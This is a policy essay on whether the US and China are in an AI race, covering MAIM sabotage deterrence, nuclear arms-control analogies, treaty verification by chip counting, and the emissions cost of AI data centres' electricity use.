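China's government wants AI in every factory, so it is competing with the United States but has a different goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference both to the limits on China's industry and to policy. The cause matters because a country short of advanced chips might emphasise applications whatever it would prefer, and its restraint could end when the shortage does.

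China's spending also suggests that it is not rushing to build superintelligence. VandeHei writes that China builds its models "on a fraction of the investment" that American ones receive. China also has much less compute than the United States, and it is split among many companies. The Chinese government held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which it would be unlikely to do if it were in a hurry to reach superintelligence, though it might do so to strengthen its own chip industry for a longer contest. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret programme, but a data centre big enough for one would be hard to hide from satellites.

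Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point to signs that neither country was in a full race in 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published the weights of many leading models. US government investment was still small in 2026, when Congress looked likely to give the Genesis Mission less than half a billion dollars. If China began to pool its companies' chips, stopped its developers from publishing their best models or kept its researchers at home, that would be much better evidence of a race than another ambitious plan.

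Chinese officials and companies are changing how they talk about AGI, however. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

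There is more evidence of a race in military AI. The defence publisher Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises the Chinese armed forces' move to "intelligentised" warfare, with autonomous and uncrewed systems. The Pentagon's memorandum calls for much the same. Each country has reason to watch the other's plans and respond to them, which is how an arms race works. But the two countries could be in an arms race in drones and battle-planning software without either government racing for superintelligence, and a supporter of premise 4 needs evidence of both races.

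On the evidence so far, China's companies are trying to match America's, its armed forces are competing in military AI, and its government mostly wants AI in use throughout the economy. The Irish researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes this story. They also think China may start to race if Americans keep saying it already is.

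### The argument over the word "race"

American politicians of both parties see an AI race with China. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared it to the space race. Vice President JD Vance has said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that a country behind in AI would be behind in everything, including military power. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect these statements in their *Lawfare* article *The AI Race Isn't Real* and reject the idea that the two countries are in a race.

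Arbel and Tokson first object that an AI race has no finish line. The space race ended when Americans stood on the Moon, but a country ahead in military AI has to keep working to stay ahead. The only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. They think officials who want such a victory should say so openly.

This is a good argument against promising victory, but it doesn't show that there is no race. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before 1914 without a finish line, and historians call that an arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "race" more narrowly, for a contest with a decisive advantage at the end. Much of the disagreement over whether a race exists comes from these two uses of the word.

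Arbel and Tokson also argue that the leader's progress helps its rivals. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta's engineers reportedly studied DeepSeek's methods after DeepSeek had built on Meta's models. So a country that speeds up may help its rival keep pace. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and EUV lithography, because these depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. That exception matters here because the American lead in compute depends on the same lithography.

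A leader whose AI merely doubled the pace of its research could extend its lead every year for as long as it kept its methods secret. Skeptics dismiss self-improving AI too quickly when they argue that, unless the returns were exponential, rivals would soon catch up once their own AI began to improve itself. Their better argument is that AI methods rarely stay secret.

Arbel and Tokson worry most about the effects of describing AI competition as a race. If each country takes the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent, this language creates a security dilemma that then seems to confirm it. They still think an American lead is worth having, and would pursue it through chip design, data centres and power generation. But they oppose using the race as a reason to skip the weighing of costs and benefits that is usual for prescription drugs or power plants. Their position is closer to that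 of many supporters of making compute a security priority than their paper's title suggests.

### What the Americans believed about the German bomb

In 1942 American scientists had good reason to think they were racing Germany to build an atomic weapon, because Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. In August 1943 the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller warned Oppenheimer that Germany might have one within months.

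By then Germany had dropped out. Its army had run the uranium research since 1939, but in early 1942 it decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the work. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that he abandoned the bomb that autumn, after physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. Roosevelt gave his final approval for the American bomb in December. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg and learned from them that Germany had neither a bomb nor a working reactor.

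Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos in December 1944, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb in July. Stafford and colleagues write that Teller had raised the possibility in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the test. Fear of Germany had been one reason to accept such risks, and it no longer applied by the time of the test.

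Overestimating Germany's atomic bomb programme was reasonable in 1942, because underestimating it could have left Hitler with the only bomb. A similar mistake about China is harder to excuse, because China publishes its plans and many of its AI models, and its large data centres are visible from space. The German case also suggests that a government should decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down, because a project as large as the Manhattan Project does not stop by itself when the rival turns out to be far behind.

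American intelligence underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build a nuclear bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

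## Whether nuclear deterrence and arms control would work for AI

Premise 4 also includes the claim that no agreement can bind a rival who races. But during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union restrained each other, at first mostly through threats and later also through treaties. Both methods now have supporters who want to adapt them to AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither of two nuclear powers strikes first, because the other would still have enough weapons left to destroy it in return. Pimpale dates this arrangement to the late 1950s. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make it work: a nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, enough of the victim's own weapons survive, those weapons are very likely to reach their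 targets, the weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because effective defences would have made retaliation less certain.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state that built superintelligence could dominate all others if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it did not. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. They think the great powers are already in this situation, with or without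 a formal agreement.

The threats escalate from spying on a developer's staff and messages to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. They then rise to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research, each working at 100 times human speed.

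They apply this to the Commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project. They doubt that China would wait quietly for such a project to succeed, and satellites could easily spot a compound full of chips in the American desert. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They still want the United States to manufacture its own advanced chips and track where chips go. They agree that compute is a matter of national security and object only to using it to seek a monopoly.

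### Whether AI meets the conditions

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens punishment after an attack, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme and say that critics are wrong to test it against every condition of MAD. For instance, a saboteur can remain anonymous and doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. That is a fair point, but a state making any threat must still make clear what the other side has to avoid and be able to detect violations. The threatened response must also be believable and harmful to the other side.

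AI development has no event as clear as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney expect a "salami slicing" problem, in which a country moves towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help would be clear enough, and that vague lines can deter too. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that the process of AIs designing their successors might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years.

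The bigger difficulty is that AI systems are taking over AI research gradually. If the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that need a person fell from 88% to 50% and then to 10%, a rival would have no obvious moment to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for a moratorium that its members would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. Both his plan and MAIM assume that AI progress passes through a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

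Detecting it would take spies, because a satellite image doesn't reveal what a data centre is computing. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. SL5 security, which Nevo thinks a national project would need, would keep such spies out. Delaney accepts in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, that people who want MAIM to work should therefore not want SL5. But a spy who can watch a model being trained can probably also steal it, which would end the developer's lead without any sabotage.

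In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps sees the main danger as a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. A faster race would also give each side more to hide, so it is unlikely to be more open.

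Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear war. Researchers at RAND argued that a state would lose about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Suppose that winning the race is worth G to a state, that its project costs C, and that sabotage stops the project with probability q. The expected value of racing is

(1 − q) × G − C

The threat therefore deters only if q is more than 1 − C/G. If the prize is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90% of the time. By contrast, about a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter a nuclear attacker if losing its own cities is 100 times as bad for it as victory is good. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage could be so reliable, because a developer can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere.

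Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and ignoring warnings would reveal its intentions. An attack on data centres that also serve paying customers would do much more damage than the loss of one project, but it would also look more like an act of war.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so MAD could deter the attacks that MAIM requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if developers learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state would also have to act before its rival's AI could overturn the nuclear balance. That early, the rival's nuclear weapons would still work, and the evidence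 that it was about to gain a decisive advantage would be weakest.

These doubts have some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States let both countries build the bomb. The sabotage that did happen, including the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, hit a country without nuclear weapons.

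China also has to believe that it is in danger. James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not make a reliable first strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they have no need to risk a war over an American lead. Karl Mueller, another contributor, and Mitre both warn that leaders may act on a false belief about the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

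*Nuclear fallacy*, published in January 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the nuclear model altogether. It argues that being first to AGI would bring such a large advantage that each side has an incentive to release an unsafe system before the other does. It describes a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is dangerous but fear coming second more. In this region, it argues, the rational choice is to ignore the risk, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the advantage.

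That last step is wrong as a general rule. A shared catastrophe still kills the people who caused it, and in the payoff tables for an AI race, holding back becomes the better choice once a rushed system is dangerous enough. The suicide region exists only if leaders think defeat is nearly as bad as extinction, or that their own restraint would hardly reduce the danger. Some leaders may well think so. The Lowy Institute concludes that the two countries have to change the game. Sabotage would do that if it worked, because a country gains nothing by moving first if its project is then disabled.

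Delaney puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts a 60% chance on it delaying the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance on the United States backing down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages the project and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, MAIM is too unreliable to prevent a race, and the risk of sabotage is high enough to make a national superintelligence project dangerous.

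### Why one nuclear agreement failed and another succeeded

The United States first formally proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept intrusive inspections, lose its veto over enforcement and give up building a bomb, in return for a promise that the Americans would eventually give up theirs. The two sides haggled until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In 1957 governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

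Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Hatz, conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) also blame the plan's failure on excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Stalin was already building his own bomb, so he might have refused a fairer offer too.

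The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) was more successful. The American defense secretary Robert McNamara had forecast that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973 and many others soon afterwards, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Both superpowers wanted to prevent this and began negotiating in Geneva in 1965. Under the treaty, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Of McNamara's eight, China, India, Israel and South Africa built bombs, and South Africa later dismantled its own.

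Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained by keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be. Freezing each country's total compute at its present level would fix the American advantage at about seven to one, and China would probably see it as another Baruch Plan. Equal totals would require the United States to give up most of its chips or let China catch up. A cap on the size of any single training run would be easier to accept, since it would apply to both countries equally and let each keep its chips for other work.

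The historian Niall Ferguson expects the weaker side to be more willing to negotiate. In the Hoover Institution working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), he argues that China needs arms control now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. He fears that China might otherwise act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's trade to gain control of the island's chip exports. Yet he also writes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, which fits Boudreaux's reading better than his own. China would have more reason than Stalin did to accept an early deal if the United States offered to limit itself immediately.

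### Whether non-proliferation is the right model

In their AI Frontiers article, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They argue that chips don't meet this condition, because China has a strong incentive to make its own and better methods reduce how many are needed. If open models are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, keeping the best chips from a country will not achieve much.

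They also argue that AI becomes more useful gradually, so a treaty would have no single event to prevent that is comparable to a country's first nuclear bomb. They would rather improve the bodies that already set standards for aircraft, medicines and telecommunications. That would suit most uses of AI, but a medicines regulator has no power over a government that is secretly training a model for cyberattacks.

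Horowitz and Kahn also say that the nuclear regime depended on a unique global consensus about the danger. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. The NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima, and both superpowers built thousands of weapons in the meantime. Governments therefore don't need to wait for full agreement about AI before limiting some of it.

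Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the right approach to governance depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear-style governance may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes large resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The largest training runs meet the last two conditions today, but a small model that anyone can download meets neither. Horowitz and Kahn are therefore right about AI in general, but their argument is weaker against a treaty that covers only the largest projects.

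Ferguson wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance to keep models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview away from everyone else, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. He would also require companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, which leaves the first proposal little time to work and means it would have to cover models that nobody has released yet.

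### What inspectors could count

Enforcing a limit on compute requires counting chips. Cottier and Bye's satellite estimate for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is too uncertain to show whether that site could train a model like Grok 3 in 100 days. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is enough chips for eleven such runs at once. But the national project that Berg and Ho describe would be impossible to hide, because it would need more than ten times the compute that China had at the end of 2025.

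Inspectors on the ground could do much better by checking serial numbers against the records of the few companies that make advanced chips and memory, though for Chinese chips they would need access to Chinese factories. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that transmit their location and AI systems that would inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. Each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with these AI inspectors.

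According to Hatz's review, Mauricio Baker concluded in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors focused on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, whose study the review also covers, favour controls on compute but warn that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to detect. Inspectors also cannot detect existing models by counting chips, and a state may have stolen or downloaded one.

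A limit on training compute would also need regular revision. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train now will take about 33,000 in a year and 11,000 in two, so a fixed limit would soon permit the models it was supposed to prevent. Lowering the limit every year would prevent this, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Such an agreement could therefore work for some years, but probably not for decades.

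Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets. This could help with systems that armies are willing to declare, but a government that wanted to hide a system would leave it unmarked.

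### American and Chinese talks

In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes. The agreement required little of them, since neither wanted to give up that decision, and it included no inspections. President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Ferguson, writing on 2 June, saw little sign of an agreement on AI arms and doubted that the summit had reassured Xi. American and Chinese officials talked again in July, and the Chinese officials defended distillation.

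The United States and China could start with steps smaller than a treaty. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) suggests a Cold War method called graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession and makes another only if the rival responds in kind. The United States might, for instance, announce a longer safety test before each major release and see whether China did the same. Such steps would also test the claim that China will race whatever the United States does.

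The US government has so far been reluctant to impose binding rules even on American companies. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order creating a voluntary review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. Under the weaker version he signed on 2 June, the government asks some developers to give it powerful models 30 days before release, but they can refuse.

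## What AI's electricity use costs decarbonisation

Premise 5 would give compute priority over other uses of public money, equipment and electricity. Supporters of decarbonisation (replacing fossil fuels to cut carbon dioxide emissions) object that a country cannot use the same clean electricity both to run AI and to replace coal and gas plants. The strength of this objection depends on how much electricity AI uses and what would otherwise have happened to that electricity.

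### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Its 2026 report on AI projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. The increase is about nine times what New York City uses in a year. The IEA also expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total.

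These figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that mostly store files or stream video. The IEA says that electricity use by "AI-focused" data centres rose 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres, and will triple by 2030. Electricity use by all data centres rose by about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025. If AI-focused sites caused that whole increase, they used about 210 terawatt-hours that year and will account for roughly nine-tenths of the growth to 2030. If other data centres' use also grew, AI's share is smaller.

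In a 2025 study summarised in AI World's *Why AI's clean energy story needs a price not just a pledge* (2026), Xiao and colleagues expect AI servers alone to add 24 to 44 million tonnes a year to US emissions by 2030. American power plants emitted about 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, according to government data quoted by Nelder (2026) in *TT#15*, so AI servers would add 2–3% to that total.

All such forecasts are uncertain, because the energy AI needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But making a video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and these uses are growing quickly.

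Data centres account for a fairly small share of the growth in the world's electricity demand. Global demand grew by 2.8% in 2025, according to REN21, an international renewable energy network, and data centres were responsible for roughly a tenth of that growth. Emerging economies will account for nearly 80% of additional consumption through 2030, and China alone for about half, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. In the United States, however, data centres may cause about half of the growth in demand over the next five years, so the objection is much more serious for American climate policy than for the world as a whole.

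### What the same electricity could have replaced

Building clean power plants reduces emissions only if fossil plants then run less. *Capacity factors for electrical power generation from renewable and nonrenewable sources* reserves the term "energy transition" for cases where clean supply replaces fossil supply rather than adding to it. Suppose a new wind farm produces one terawatt-hour a year. If demand stays the same, coal or gas plants can produce one terawatt-hour less. If a new data centre uses the wind farm's output, the fossil plants produce as much as before. Emissions don't rise, but the country misses out on a reduction. This is an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of a resource, and it arises even when a company can truthfully say that its data centre runs on wind.

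The size of the loss depends on which fuel the electricity would have replaced. A typical coal plant emits about 950 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a typical gas plant about 410. If the extra 465 terawatt-hours had replaced fossil power instead, the world would have avoided

465 billion kWh × 0.95 kg ≈ 440 million tonnes a year (coal)

465 billion kWh × 0.41 kg ≈ 190 million tonnes a year (gas)

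The two emission factors are round numbers, but they fit American data. The United States sold about 4,060 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, with 17% of generation from coal and 40% from gas. Applying the factors to these figures gives emissions of about 1,320 million tonnes, somewhat below the actual 1,485 million. The gap is partly because plants must generate more than they sell to cover transmission losses.

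The result for coal is higher than the 350 million tonnes that the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035 because it measures the emissions that the same electricity could have avoided elsewhere. The IEA counts emissions from the plants that supply data centres, so a data centre running on wind power counts as zero.

It also assumes that each unit of clean power would replace one unit of fossil power. *Decarbonizing energy*, a statistical study of OECD countries, finds that renewables there have displaced fossil generation almost one for one, which supports this assumption.

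But 440 million tonnes is an upper bound. Some of the supply exists only because data centre owners paid for it or utilities built it to serve them. If half of the 465 terawatt-hours would have been available anyway, the loss falls to about 220 million tonnes for coal and 95 million for gas. Much of the clean power is also in regions with no coal plants left to close, where the right comparison is with gas.

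### Whether new demand is absorbing clean power

Felix Creutzig and Diana Ürge-Vorsatz think this loss has been happening worldwide for a decade and that AI has recently begun adding to it. Their two-page article in *Nature Reviews Clean Technology*, *Energy demand and decarbonization in 2025 and beyond* (2026), compares the growth of renewables with the growth of demand, which has outpaced clean supply. Wind and solar generation has quadrupled since the 2015 Paris climate agreement, adding about 3,550 terawatt-hours, yet the power sector's emissions rose by 1.8 billion tonnes, according to African Eye Report's *Nature Warns AI Energy Demand Could Undermine Decarbonisation*.

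In the first three quarters of 2025, clean power grew faster than demand for the first time. Welstead (2026) reports in *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* that Creutzig and Ürge-Vorsatz fear data centres and air conditioning will reverse this. They also blame electric transport and bigger cars, and recommend policies that limit demand as well as add supply.

Their comparison shows that demand absorbed the new clean power, but not how much AI contributed. Data centres' electricity use is on course to grow by about 93 terawatt-hours a year until 2030. Wind and solar generation grew by an average of about 355 terawatt-hours a year over the past decade and is now growing much faster than that. *A view of the sustainable computing landscape* gives a higher share for the United States, where the largest data centres increased their use by 19 terawatt-hours in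 2021, before the first popular chatbots. That increase was equal to nearly half of the country's 44 terawatt-hours of new renewable supply.

AI also differs from some other new uses of electricity. An electric car adds to demand for power but replaces a petrol car, and a heat pump replaces a boiler. When data centres take clean power that electric cars would have used, the climate impact of AI includes the emissions those cars would have saved.

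### Clean-power contracts, new reactors and batteries

Technology companies reply that they pay for their own clean power. They usually do this through a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's output at an agreed price for many years. A solar farm's developer can use such a contract to borrow the money to build. If the farm would not have been built otherwise, clean supply rises along with demand, and the data centre takes little power from other users.

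Not every contract has this effect. In an article from MIT Sloan, the management researcher John Sterman criticises a technology firm for claiming that its new AI data centre would run entirely on carbon-free power from a nuclear plant. The plant was already supplying the grid, so its former customers have to get their electricity elsewhere, probably from gas. Timing is another weakness, because a company can buy as much solar power over a year as its data centre uses and still draw on gas plants every night. Some contracts now require the clean plant to produce power in the same hours as the data centre uses it, which is harder and costs more.

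Companies bought record amounts of clean energy in 2024 and 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but their own emissions kept rising. Over roughly the first five years of their climate commitments, emissions rose by nearly 50% at Google, 33% at Amazon, more than 23% at Microsoft and more than 60% at Meta. These totals include much besides electricity, such as construction and Amazon's deliveries, so they are weak evidence against the clean energy contracts. They do show that clean power purchases have not kept pace with the companies' growth.

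The case for AI as a customer is stronger for technologies that are still expensive. New reactor designs and batteries that last for days need buyers who will pay extra for the first few, which ordinary utilities seldom do. The IEA reports that a data centre operator recently signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record. It expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. They need batteries anyway, because an AI data centre's load can swing by more than half within a second. If early orders bring prices down for everyone, data centres could eventually add more clean supply than they use. But data centres are already drawing power, while reactors take many years to build.

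In November 2026, the United Nations climate conference in Turkey launched a pledge for companies and countries to run data centres on clean energy and to disclose more about their power use and emissions. The pledge is voluntary and adds no penalty for burning gas.

### What American data centres emit

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues at Harvard produced the most detailed study so far, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). They examined 403 of the largest American sites between May 2024 and April 2025, checking the buildings on satellite images and collecting or inferring each site's electrical capacity, which averaged 40 megawatts. Assuming that a site draws 58% of its capacity on average, they estimated that the sites use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.8% of American electricity consumption. They then attributed each site's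 electricity to all the power plants on its regional grid, so that a plant generating a tenth of the region's electricity was counted as supplying a tenth of the site's.

In a draft released in June, the Harvard team estimated emissions of 37 to 54 million tonnes and found that the data centres' electricity was 48% dirtier than the national average. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports a total of 25.7 million tonnes from the version published in November. That is 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is lower than the draft's national average of 370. The new total is more believable because the fuel mix in the draft, 15.2% coal and 38.2% gas, would produce about 300 grams per kilowatt-hour at typical emission rates. The best reading of the study is therefore that large data centres are about as dirty as the rest of the American grid,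 and that the June figures overstate the problem.

The method divides up existing emissions rather than estimating what they would be without data centres. When a new data centre switches on, gas and coal plants supply the extra power, because nuclear plants and wind farms already run as much as they can. A new data centre therefore probably adds more emissions than its average share suggests, unless it brings new clean supply with it. The 403 sites also do a great deal besides AI.

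The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning research group, estimated the effect of additional demand using ReEDS, a government model of the American grid. The model looks for the cheapest set of power plants and transmission lines that meets demand in each region, year by year, under a given set of policies. The group ran it with different amounts of data centre growth and different energy policies (Clemmer 2026, *Powering Data Centers with Clean Energy Could Avoid Trillions*). In the middle growth case, data centre capacity rises from 31 gigawatts in 2023 to 78 in 2030.

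Under current policies, the fossil fuel burned for data centres could raise power plant emissions by 19% over the next decade. The group estimates the damage to health and the climate at $1.6 trillion. With policies that would cut emissions by 95% by 2050, the same data centres would run mostly on wind and solar, and renewables would supply more than 60% of the country's electricity by 2035. Electricity costs up to 2035 would be $291 billion (12%) higher, but the group estimates that the avoided damage would be worth far more.

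Clemmer's organisation wants these policies, and a model that minimises costs will place a wind farm wherever it is cheapest, while a real developer may face years of local opposition. The comparison is still useful because it holds data centre growth constant. It suggests that the United States could have the data centres and falling emissions if it paid about an eighth more for power over the next decade. On that view, the main problem is energy policy, and AI's demand for electricity worsens the effects of bad policy.

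### Emissions in 2025 and 2026

American power plants emitted 4% more carbon dioxide in 2025 than in 2024, after a long period of decline. Bittle (2026), in *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal*, reports that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) blamed a 13% rise in coal generation, caused partly by large data centres. For 2026, the EIA expects coal generation to fall by 8% and the country's total energy emissions by 1.7%, despite record electricity use, according to Fazal (2026), in *U.S. Coal Power Drops 8% in 2026 as CO2 Emissions Fall 1.7%*. Canary Media, in *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use*, also expects power plants to emit less this year.

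By a rough calculation, American data centres could account for between a fifth and a half of the 4% rise in 2025, and AI for less than that. Data centres used 4.6% of American electricity in 2024, or about 180 terawatt-hours. If their use grew by 17% in 2025, as it did at data centres worldwide, they used about 30 terawatt-hours more. Supplying all of that from coal would have emitted about 29 million tonnes, and supplying it from gas about 12 million, compared with a total rise of about 57 million. American data centres may have grown faster than the world's, which would raise these shares.

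Coal generation rose by about 80 terawatt-hours, far more than data centres could have used. Higher gas prices probably explain much of the rest, since utilities burn more coal when gas is expensive.

Data centres kept growing in 2026, so they can't explain why emissions rose the year before but were expected to fall that year. The EIA expects solar generation to grow by 21% and wind by 7% in 2026, adding about 90 terawatt-hours, which is more than the increase in electricity sales. But without new data centres, the same solar and wind farms could have replaced even more coal, so AI has probably made emissions higher in both years than they would otherwise have been. Emissions are forecast to fall by only 0.1% in 2027, because higher emissions from gas will almost cancel the reductions from coal and oil.

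### Gas plants, turbines and grid connections

The main worry for later years is the gas plants that many developers plan to build next to their data centres because they can't get a grid connection quickly. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) reports that Global Energy Monitor, a research group, counted 189 gigawatts of such plans by mid-2026, roughly double the total six months earlier.

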